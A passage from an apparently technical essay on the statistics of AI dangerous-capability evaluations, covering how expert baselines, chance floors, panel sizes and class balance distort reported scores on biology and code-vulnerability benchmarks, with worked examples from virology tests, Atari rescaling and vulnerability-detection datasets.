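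OpenAI reports smaller but still large gaps. On an open-ended test of errors in published protocols, 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how learned through practice and seldom written down, the 80th-percentile score was 63% and the consensus score was 80%. A model that scored 70% would be above most individual experts but below the consensus. For a virology test in the same document, OpenAI gives only a human average, 40%. "Above the human baseline" therefore means different things for different tests, even within a single model card.

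A consensus baseline is appropriate if the worry is that a model could replace a whole team whose members check each other's work. But a model that scores far below the consensus could still greatly help a novice working alone, so using the consensus as the only cut-off would leave a wide range of useful assistance unflagged.

Each answer in the Virology Capabilities Test's key is the agreed view of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the experts' 22.1% score as showing that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what experts collectively think. A panel that reached the same consensus as the question writers would get full marks by definition. SecureBio has also noticed a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differ from the key, and it is unclear whether the models or the virologists are wrong.

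### Why many questions do not make up for few people

An expert baseline is estimated from a sample of people, so a different sample would have given a different number. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the experts' scores and n is the number of experts. Liu and colleagues report standard errors, so a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval for each task.

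For the DNA fragment task, the standard error is 0.12. With only 12 people, the estimate of the spread of scores is itself uncertain, so the interval extends 2.20 standard errors on either side of the mean (from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom), compared with 1.96 for a large panel. The margin is 2.20 × 0.12, or 0.26, and the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.59.

| ABC-Bench task | Experts | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
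|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.59 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.41 |

The negative lower limit is impossible, a sign that the standard formula is only rough when the panel is small and the scores are lopsided. The widths are still informative. Suppose an agent scores 0.45 on the fragment task, with a floor of 0. Its rescaled score is 0.45/0.33, or 1.36, so it seems to have passed the average expert. Using the top of the interval as the ceiling gives 0.76, and using the bottom gives more than 6.

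Running the model more times would barely help. If the model's standard error is 0.02, the standard error of the difference between the model and the experts is √(0.02² + 0.12²), or 0.122. Eliminating the model's error completely would reduce this only to 0.120. To bring the experts' standard error down to 0.05, Liu and colleagues would have needed about 70 people on this task. At their rates, that means $14,000 in payments and up to 350 hours of work, which is a lot for one task but little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

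Percentiles from small panels are even less reliable. The 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-highest score. Even if the 12 are a random sample of all qualified scientists, there is a 7% chance that they all score below the true 80th percentile. A 91% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the panel's sixth-highest score to its highest. OpenAI's 36.4% is more precise than a panel of 12 can support, although it works well as an arbitrary threshold that the company fixed in advance.

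Adding questions to a test makes the score of whoever takes it more precise. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the 95% intervals for models are about ±2 points on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and between ±4 and ±5 on the 408 in chemistry. But we can't learn from a longer test how experts who didn't take it would have scored.

The two sources of error can be written separately. Let τ be the standard deviation of true ability among experts, p their average accuracy, n the number of experts and q the number of questions each of them answers. Then, for a fixed set of questions,

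variance of the expert mean ≈ τ²/n + p(1 − p)/(nq)

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. With τ at 15 points and p at 60%, two experts who each answer 1,273 questions give a standard error of about 11 points. Twenty experts who each answer 100 questions give one of 3.5 points, from fewer answers in total. (The model's score must then come from the same 100 questions, or differences in difficulty will add to the error.)

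A sample of two experts is too small to give a usable estimate of uncertainty. If WMDP's 60.5% came from one expert who scored 55% and another who scored 66%, the standard error would be 5.5 points. With two experts, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 12.7, so the margin would be ±70 points and the interval would be wider than the whole scale. Outside knowledge rules out most of that range, but the baseline is still only two people's results, so a model that beats it by five points has not been shown to beat biologists in general.

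### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can make these calculations only if evaluators publish the necessary data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard sets a minimum requirement and a fuller one for reporting human baselines.

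| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, fields of expertise, and education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary statistic | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during testing |

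All of this belongs in the model report, even if another organisation ran the human test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented panel of 15 experts who have eight hours, earn $200 an hour and receive bonuses for high scores. The panel's average score is 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. So even in an example meant to show good practice, with five times ABC-Bench's minimum hourly pay, the average is uncertain by about ten points each way.

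An evaluator without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point. Good reasons include legal barriers, prohibitive cost, or earlier models already scoring far above experts. The alternative might be a stronger AI model's score or a structured survey of specialists about which scores would worry them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that evaluators who compare models only with other models may miss a gradual rise in risk, a problem Ziosi and colleagues likened to a frog in slowly heating water.

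*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. All three reports included versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals for its model but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A reader would need both to judge whether a model differed from the experts.

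Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, but the virologists had taken a harder version of the test than the model. The virologists had to identify every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. o3 scored 59% when it picked a single answer and 44% on the harder version, although the question sets also differed slightly. A human score from the harder version is therefore too low a bar for a model that takes the easier one.

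These three reports were among the most detailed available, but the sample is small and now well over a year old. Reporting is no better elsewhere in AI. Kang and colleagues audited the papers behind 101 vision benchmarks and found that 49 reported a human baseline. Only one of those gave a time limit, and 28 did not say how many people took part. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since some of the human tests may have been well run. However, they could not reproduce every result. One benchmark has a published human accuracy of 98.95%, but their participants, who could not zoom in, reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions.

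A 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues found similar weaknesses across AI evaluation, including samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different test items for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Drawing on that review, McCaslin and colleagues advise choosing the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out in advance how many people the test needs to detect a difference that matters. The estimate of 70 experts for the DNA fragment task comes from a simpler, related calculation.

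### A scale based on the whole world

There is also a more radical response to the question of who counts as an expert, which is to use everyone. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is p, the difficulty level is

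L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A model's ability is then a position on the same scale.

Describing a model's capability by how many people share it is appealing for risk assessment, because the danger depends partly on how many people can already do the harmful thing. An expert baseline compares the model with only a few selected people. A statement such as "this model can do what one person in 100,000 can do" shows how rare the ability is, and it would be comparable across tests.

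Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate worldwide success rates. They start with results from school assessments, reasoning tests and a large British health study. They give a language model each question, the success rate in the group that took it, and descriptions of that group and the world population, and ask it to estimate the worldwide rate.

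To check the method, they had language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger participants. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the full sample's results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the ordering of the questions worse on the more varied and international dataset, which is discouraging for a method meant to extrapolate to the entire world.

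The scales also needed different bases. Romero and colleagues estimate a base of about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. Level 3 would then mean one person in about 130 for knowledge and one in about 33,000 for volume. They estimate a base close to 1 for comprehension, so higher levels are hardly rarer than lower ones.

The method would be even harder to apply to dangerous-capability tests. Its data come from text-only questions that a fair share of ordinary people can answer, whereas most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image and are too hard for most virologists. If one person in a million could answer such a question, a random sample would need a million people to include one success on average. The estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on the language model's judgment of how rare the skill is, and only a few dozen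 specialists could provide answers to check it against.

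## What to do when experts score at or below chance

The rescaling formula works only if the ceiling, here the expert average, is above the floor, the score expected from guessing. Suppose guessing earns 25% on a test and the experts average 22%. The denominator is then 22 − 25 = −3. A model that scores 30% gets 5/(−3), or −1.67, while a model that scores 20% gets +1.67, so their order is reversed. An evaluator with a cut-off at expert level, 1.0, would flag the model that scored 20%, which is worse than guessing, and clear the one that scored 30%.

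A small positive gap between expert accuracy and chance preserves the models' ranking but inflates their scores. If chance is 25% and the experts average 27%, a model at 31% scores 6/2, or 3.0. It appears to have three times the experts' ability, although its accuracy is only four percentage points higher.

Checking that the gap is positive is not enough, because the expert baseline has sampling error. Suppose the 27% has a standard error of 3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 21% to 33%. If the true figure is 33%, the model's rescaled score is 0.75. As the figure falls towards 25%, the rescaled score rises without limit. Just below 25% it becomes a huge negative number, and at 21% it is −1.5. The data are therefore compatible with every value above 0.75 and every value below −1.5, a range too wide to guide a decision. Even if the true expert average is 27%, sampling error would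 put about one panel in four below 25% and reverse the ranking.

Uncertainty in the expert baseline adds a relative error to the rescaled score roughly equal to the baseline's standard error divided by the gap between the expert score and chance. To keep that error to a quarter or less, the gap must be at least four standard errors. In this example, the experts would need to score at least 37%.

TASTE, the test of judging AI safety proposals, shows how much can depend on this. The best model's rescaled score was 0.37 with the human estimate of 77% as the ceiling. With the researchers' 53% agreement before discussion as the ceiling, it would be 10/3, or 3.3. (The 53% covers a wider set of judgments, so it isn't a fair ceiling for the 92 pairs, but an evaluator in a hurry could easily use it.)

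### A published reversal

The clearest published example is the Atari game Video Pinball. Researchers who train AI systems on Atari games usually rescale each score so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. In Video Pinball, under one set of test conditions, random play scored higher than the human. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* gives the raw scores for three systems, and the usual rescaling formula, unmodified, would rank them in reverse order.

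| Player | Raw score | Plain formula | With the denominator made positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,641 | 100% | −100% |
| DQN | 20,228 | 4.7% | −4.7% |
| Random play | 20,452 | 0% | 0% |
| Double DQN | 148,884 | −2,670% | 2,670% |
| Double DQN (tuned) | 367,823 | −7,221% | 7,221% |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) prints the plain formula, but its published scores for the three systems match the last column. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues say they take the absolute value of the denominator, which affects only Video Pinball. They warn that this game has a large effect on the average, but say they kept the method so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones.

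The tuned system averages 475% over 49 games. Without Video Pinball its average is 335%, and with the plain formula it would be 180%. Its median, 117%, is a much safer summary because one absurd value hardly changes it.

Taking the absolute value of the denominator puts the systems back in order, but the scores still mean very little, because the human is now at −100% and one unit on the scale is the distance by which a person fell short of random play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes another common patch, which is to clip the rescaled score to between 0 and 1. Clipping is worse if the denominator is negative. In the opening example, it would give the model at 30% a score of 0 and the model at 20% a score of 1, and a reader couldn't tell from those scores that the order was reversed.

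Video Pinball also shows how unstable rescaled scores are when the gap between human and random play is small. With different starting positions and five minutes of play instead of thirty, the human scored slightly higher than random play, 17,298 to 16,257. DQN's rescaled score was 2,539% under those conditions and −4.7% under the thirty-minute conditions. In Double Dunk, where only 1.6 points separated human and random play, the three systems got −350%, 600% and 981%. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) had already warned that dividing by a reference score close to zero could turn ordinary results into scores in the thousands.

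### The virologists' 22.1%

Virologists scored 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known expert score that seems to be below chance. AI Frontiers describes the test only as 322 multiple-choice questions, and a reader who assumes four options and one right answer would put chance at 25%.

But the virologists took the harder version described earlier, in which they had to identify every correct option. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* likewise lists an expert score of 22.0% beside model results from the multiple-response version. A random guesser would score 6.25% on that version if there were four options, and less if there were more. Even a guesser who was told that two of the four options were right would score only 16.7%, so the virologists scored above chance.

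SecureBio published scores for three models that show what the mistake would do.

| Model | Raw score | Rescaled, floor of 25% | Rescaled, floor of 6.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | −6.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | −4.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | −3.0 | 1.7 |

With the wrong floor, the strongest model comes last and all three seem to have no capability at all. With the right one, all three are well past the average virologist. The exact number of options matters much less than the marking rule: with ten options, o3 would still get 2.0. (The models took the whole test and the virologists took only questions in their specialties, so these ratios are approximate.)

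Question format also has a large effect on models' scores. In Meta's own test of biological knowledge, Code World Model scored 69.5% on questions with one correct answer and 28.7% on questions with several. Meta's report gives expert scores of 31% and 33% on two related SecureBio tests, both of which are multiple-response.

Experts' average score can also be low because a test mixes question formats. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They were right about 20% of the time, but many of the 405 questions required a number or a written prediction, which a guesser would almost never get right, so a chance floor of 25% would be far too high for that test.

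### Are there any real cases?

There appears to be no verified case of qualified experts scoring below chance on a published dangerous-capability test. Experts could score below chance on LAB-Bench, the set of biology research tasks in the earlier example of models doing so, because people as well as models could decline to answer. But in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that nine people with or studying for PhDs got 67.7% of all its literature questions right, and 73.8% of those they attempted, both far above chance.

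Some expert baselines are so close to the floor that it's hard to tell how far an agent exceeds them. On ABC-Bench's robot-programming task, the interval for the experts' average score ran from about 0 to 0.41. Scores on that task can't be negative, so neither can the baseline, but an agent scoring 0.45 could be just above the average expert or many times better.

Outside safety testing, experts sometimes do no better than chance. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page to see which sells more. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 specialists to predict the winners of real A/B tests. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their predictions scored about 0 against the real results but 0.53 against one another. Because they shared beliefs, the 15 specialists provided about as much information as 1.8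 independent experts. Dooskin also cites a public contest in which more than 200 professionals averaged 29% on eight tests, and calls that indistinguishable from chance. This can be true only if each test had three or four possible answers. Someone who assumed two would think the professionals had done much worse than guessing.

A case from social reasoning is equally hard to interpret. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people recognised social support with 45% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. Over 330 trials, that is 1.8 standard errors below chance, just short of the usual standard for significance. But the paper also lists three options for the task. If a guesser picks each option equally often, chance is 33% and the participants scored well above it.

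### Causes and how to check for them

Abstention is the easiest cause to diagnose. Experts who attempt only 40% of the questions and get 60% of those right have an overall accuracy of 24%. The *LAB-Bench* documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, uses "precision" to mean accuracy on attempted questions.

Accuracy and precision also need different floors. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes how LAB-Bench shuffles the option to decline in with the answers. With one right answer and three wrong ones, someone who picks blindly among all five options gets 20% accuracy and 25% precision. The choice of measure can also determine whether a system outperforms people. Skarlinski and colleagues' system PaperQA2 beat people on precision (85.2% against 73.8%) but did about as well as them on accuracy (66.0% against 67.7%).

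People who make little effort often skip questions. Careless clicking only pulls a score towards chance, but skipping questions can take it below chance. LAB-Bench includes 41 Cloning Scenarios, molecular biology problems that a trained person would need at least ten minutes to answer. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) says that the human test-takers often did not think these problems worth the time, so the baseline "may be unreasonably low". *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since passed the human level on these problems, and repeats the caveat. Evaluators should check completion rates, time per question, and whether the people who spent longer did better. Paying for correct answers also helps. Skarlinski and colleagues offered $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance.

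Choosing questions based on a group's answers can push that group's score below chance without any change in what its members know. On GPQA's four-option science questions, skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps only questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Suppose three non-experts each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and the designers keep only the questions that at least two of them missed. On those questions, the same three people would average 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while three new people of equal ability would still average 34%. The same thing would happen to experts if a designer kept the questions they had missed. The baseline should therefore always come from people whose answers were not used to choose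 the questions.

Errors in the answer key can push experts below chance, but it takes many more of them to do this to a strong panel than to a weak one. Suppose experts would score 65% on four-option questions with a correct key, and never match the key where it is wrong. More than 60% of the answers in the key would have to be wrong to bring them below 25%, the score expected by chance. For experts who would otherwise score 30%, about 17% would be enough. An error rate of that size is plausible. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that adding AI-written wrong options to make one of them harder had produced questions with more than one correct answer.

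One useful check is whether the experts who miss a question choose the same wrong option. In *ChemExplain*, chemists who missed a question usually chose different wrong options, as one would expect if they didn't know the answer and the answer key was correct. Some agreement is normal, since two people guessing at random among three wrong options will pick the same one a third of the time. Much more agreement than that suggests an incorrect answer key, a second right answer, or a trick option that appeals to people who know the subject.

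To tell a wrong answer key from a trick question, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the expert panel. The evaluator can show the experts the source or experiment behind the official answer. If they accept that they were wrong, they had a real misconception, and if they don't, the key needs rechecking. Even a key based on real-world outcomes can be unreliable. In Dooskin's main collection of A/B tests, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests with no statistically significant difference between the two pages.

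Confidence ratings can also help explain a low score. In *SciPredict*, experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. People without relevant knowledge could not have sorted the questions so well. If the experts had done worst on the questions they were most confident about, trick questions or a faulty answer key would be a more likely explanation.

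Sometimes the only problem is that the panel is small. If experts' true average is 30% and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a panel of five has a 23% chance of averaging below 25%. For a panel of fifty, the chance is about 1%.

### A decision procedure

1. Recheck the format and the key before doing anything with the score. Confirm the marking rule, recalculate the floor, count the skipped questions, and ask a specialist who did not write the test to answer the questions that most of the panel missed. Automated screening can help with this but can't replace the specialist. When Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 look for writing errors, it agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, while a rule that never reported an error would have agreed 74% of the time.
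2. Compare the gap between experts and floor with its standard error. If it is negative or smaller than two standard errors, withhold the rescaled score. Between two and four, publish it only with an interval. (These limits are rules of thumb, but it is important to set them before seeing the model's result.)
3. Report the raw scores of the model and the experts with their intervals, alongside the floor. The difference between model and experts in percentage points is also safe, because it involves no division.
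4. Choose another reference point. It could be full marks, a better-motivated panel, or a direct test of whether the work succeeds. *LABBench2* takes the last approach to cloning: the model must design a complete procedure, and software simulates whether it would work.

With full marks as the ceiling, the two models from the opening example score 0.07 and −0.07. These scores correctly rank the models and show that both perform close to chance.

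Percentiles are informative in the last step only if the experts score clearly above chance, as the virologists did. They avoid the problem of a bad denominator, but if most experts score below 25%, a model that guesses blindly will beat most of them. "Better than 60% of experts" would then sound alarming without being evidence of capability.

### Does a failed baseline show that a task is harmless?

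Low scores from trained biologists don't show that a task is an impractical route to a weapon, or that a model matching them is no threat, because people can fail a test of an ability they have. The experts in *SciPredict* were wrong on about 80% of the questions and still knew a great deal. Virologists who score 22% in an examination run successful experiments at work, where they can repeat a step or ask a colleague. AI Frontiers similarly complains that some companies' cut-offs are so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might count as not concerning.

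A better version of the argument is that if experts do the real work successfully but fail the questions, the work may not depend on what the questions measure. This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because a low score would then be as weak a sign of safety as a high score would be of danger.

Ho and Berg sensibly consider poor results on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results highly ambiguous. But poor results are reassuring only if capable people pass the test. If virologists and guessers get the same score, a model with that score could be as ignorant as the guessers or as capable as the virologists.

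If the answer key is sound and a model scores well above chance where a large, motivated panel of experts does not, the model can do something the experts can't, and an evaluator should not dismiss the result. Whether it matters depends on the task. Predicting which web page will sell more is harmless, but if the questions concern steps where real attempts to grow a virus fail, the model may offer help that an attacker could not get from any ordinary expert.

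## Metrics that change with the mix of cases

In a detection task, the model looks at a series of cases and picks out the ones that belong to some category, such as functions (short blocks of code) with a security flaw among functions without one, or toxic proteins among harmless ones. The share of cases that belong to the category is called the class balance. Changing it can raise or lower several of the most common metrics even when the model treats each kind of case exactly as before, and it also changes the metrics' floors. By contrast, doubling the number of questions on a question-and-answer test doesn't change the chance level.

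### The metrics and their floors

Call the cases that belong to the category positive and the rest negative. Each yes-or-no answer is then a true positive (TP, a positive case that the model flags), a false negative (FN, a positive case that it misses), a false positive (FP, a negative case that it flags) or a true negative (TN, a negative case that it leaves alone). Two rates describe how the model treats each kind of case:

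- true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), also called recall or sensitivity
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative cases that set off a false alarm

When positives are rare, a model can get high plain accuracy by always answering "no", as in the earlier yes/no example. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a case with 1% positives in which always answering "no" is 99% accurate, while a model that catches 80% of the positives is only 94.9% accurate.

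Researchers therefore use other metrics. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones.

Two more metrics apply when the model scores each case, which lets an evaluator rank the cases from most to least suspicious. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the evaluator lowers the score needed for a flag. The area under the curve is the probability that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive case as the evaluator works down the ranking.

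With p for the share of positive cases:

| Metric | Formula | Floor | Changes with class balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | p | Yes |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2p / (1 + p) | Yes |
| Average precision | Mean precision at each positive case | About p | Yes |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0 | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 0.5 | No |
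| ROC area | Chance that a positive outscores a negative | 0.5 | No |

The floor for F1 is the score from always answering yes. Flagging a random share r of the cases gives an F1 of about 2rp/(r + p), where p is the share of cases that are positive, and this is highest when r is 1. The floor for average precision is above p on small tests. With one positive and one negative case, for example, p is 0.5 but a random ranking averages 0.75.

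An F1 score means little without a floor to compare it with, such as the score from random guessing on the same test. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), the best model had an F1 of 20.69% on a benchmark where vulnerable code was rare. That is far below the 67% that always answering yes would score on a balanced test, but random guessing scored only about 4% on this benchmark, so the model had some skill. A simple classifier that used only summary statistics about the code scored 20.32%, which is probably a better floor than guessing if an evaluator wants to measure understanding of security.

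At the other extreme, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models only on vulnerable functions. False alarms were impossible, so any model that flagged anything had 100% precision. Always answering yes would give a perfect F1. The floor therefore equals the ceiling, and the rescaled score is undefined for the same reason as when experts score at chance.

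### Why F1 depends on class balance

Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N cases, there are tpN true positives, (1 − t)pN false negatives and f(1 − p)N false positives. Putting these into the formula for F1 and dividing through by pN gives

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − p)/p)

The class balance appears only in the last term, which is the number of false alarms per positive case. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derive equivalent formulas.

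Suppose a detector flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. In 10,000 cases split evenly, it finds 4,000 of the 5,000 positives and raises 500 false alarms. If only 100 of the 10,000 are positive, it finds 80 and raises 990 false alarms.

| Share positive | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy | F1 of always yes | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
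| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The last column rescales F1, using the always-yes score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. At 10%, it is (0.59 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.50. This rescaled score hardly changes between 50% and 10% but drops to 0.12 at 1%, so an evaluator who checked only the first two balances might wrongly think that subtracting the floor had solved the problem. The floor and the detector's F1 both fall as positives become rarer, but at different rates. The detector's MCC also falls, by two thirds, even though the floor for MCC is always 0.

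An evaluator also has to say which class counts as positive. Baygin and colleagues give a set of results where F1 is 0.727 if the rare class is positive and 0.984 if the common class is positive, while the MCC is 0.715 in both cases.

### The same ranking at two balances

Ranking metrics also differ in whether they change with the mix of cases. In November 2026, Baygin and colleagues compared ROC area and average precision on two artificial test sets. For the first, they drew scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases from bell curves with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. For the second, they kept the positives and used 99 copies of each negative, which reduced the share of positives to 1% without changing how well the scores separated the two groups.

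| | 50% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Average precision | 0.884 | 0.354 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | 0.512 | 0.011 |

Rescaling average precision with the random ranking as the floor gives 0.76 for the balanced set and 0.35 for the second set, so subtracting the floor doesn't remove the effect of the mix here either. The second set's raw score of 0.354 is 32 times the expected score of a random ranking. Someone who saw only the raw scores might think the detector was much worse on the second set, even though it separated the two groups equally well on both.

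### Recomputing the score at a fixed balance

Calibrated metrics are based on precision but do not depend on the share of positives in the test set. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* because of a problem in fraud detection. Their system's score on a precision-based metric was falling over time, but so was the share of fraudulent transactions, so they could not tell from the metric whether the system had become worse.

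The method is to choose a reference balance p₀ and multiply the number of false positives by

w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

before calculating precision or F1. This gives the score that the detector would have earned if a share p₀ of the cases had been positive. For the detector at 1%, with a reference balance of 50%, w is about 0.0101, and the 990 false alarms count as 10. Calibrated F1 is 160/(160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84, the same as on the balanced test. An older method discards random cases until the test has the desired balance, then repeats this many times and averages the results. Siblini and colleagues got almost identical values from the formula on a set of credit-card transactions.

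Calibration assumes that a test with a different balance of cases would still contain the same kinds of cases. If a designer makes a test more realistic by adding thousands of trivial functions that are obviously not vulnerable, the false-positive rate will fall, and nobody could have predicted that by reweighting the old results.

The reference balance is also a choice. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that metrics calibrated to 50% produced model rankings closer to those from ROC area than to those from the original metrics. They recommend setting p₀ to suit the task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used calibrated F1 to match features inside a language model to topics such as baseball. A reference balance of 50% worked badly, and they settled on 0.1%. They also found the metric very noisy for topics with few positive examples,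 so they excluded topics with fewer than 50 such examples.

### Metrics for the model and metrics for the user

Whether a metric should ignore class balance depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A metric that stays the same when only the test set's composition changes makes sense for checking whether this year's model is a better detector than last year's. Li simulated 156 datasets with different shares of positives and compared 18 metrics on five kinds of model. ROC area varied least, both in its values and in how it ranked the models. Li considers precision a way to interpret a result, not a property of the model. Opitz (2024) reaches a similar view theoretically in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Of the common metrics Opitz analyses, balanced accuracy meets all five proposed criteria, including a known chance level and independence from class balance. It equals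 plain accuracy on a test reweighted so that every class is the same size, which also makes it a calibrated metric.

But people who use a detector have to deal with its false alarms. Siblini and colleagues object that ROC area gives these too little weight, because it measures them against the huge number of negative cases. When negatives are that common, even a false-positive rate of 10% produces many alarms to check. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, so about 3% are positive. On all of PrimeVul, the detector in the worked example would find about 5,600 vulnerable functions and raise about 22,900 false alarms.

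Ding and colleagues think even F1 is too lenient, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They propose adjusting each detector until its false-positive rate is below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and then reporting the share of vulnerabilities it misses. At 0.5%, a detector would raise at most 1,144 false alarms on PrimeVul. This measure depends only on the two rates, so it does not change with class balance. It is attractive for a safety test because it combines that stability with a limit based on a judgment about how many false alarms people can handle in real code.

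Which errors matter more depends on whether the user is defending or attacking. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that too many false positives can overload the analysts who check them, and too many misses make an automatic detector unsafe to rely on. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, found that a very high share of the warnings from both AI-based and traditional tools were false, which hindered practical use. A defender may still prefer many false alarms to one serious miss. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of the five settings they tried, the one with the best F1 (0.738) had the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, and the one with the worst F1 (0.515) had the lowest, at 274.

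An attacker may need only one vulnerability, so misses matter little and false alarms waste time. Suppose that checking a function takes an hour and 1% of functions are vulnerable. Without help, the attacker needs 100 hours on average to find a vulnerability. The detector in the worked example has a precision of 7.5%, which reduces this to about 13 hours. Its F1 is only 0.14, yet it cuts the attacker's work by a factor of more than seven. The saving is smaller on a balanced test, where the attacker would need two hours without the detector and just over one hour with it. So as vulnerabilities become rarer, F1 falls while the detector becomes more useful compared with checking functions at random.

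This calculation also assumes that a person checks the alarms. If an AI agent can test its own findings by trying to exploit them, false alarms use up computation instead of expert time, and the true-positive rate may matter more than precision. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known critical flaws in web applications, avoids this problem by scoring whether an agent can complete the attack.

### A security test with two balances

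*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a balanced set of functions and on one with fewer vulnerable cases. The results below are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, without extra training or examples.

| | Balanced set | Imbalanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 2,026 | 6,051 |
| Share vulnerable | 50.3% | 16.8% |
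| F1 | 0.546 | 0.302 |
| F1 of always answering "vulnerable" | 0.669 | 0.288 |
| ROC area | 0.482 | 0.559 |

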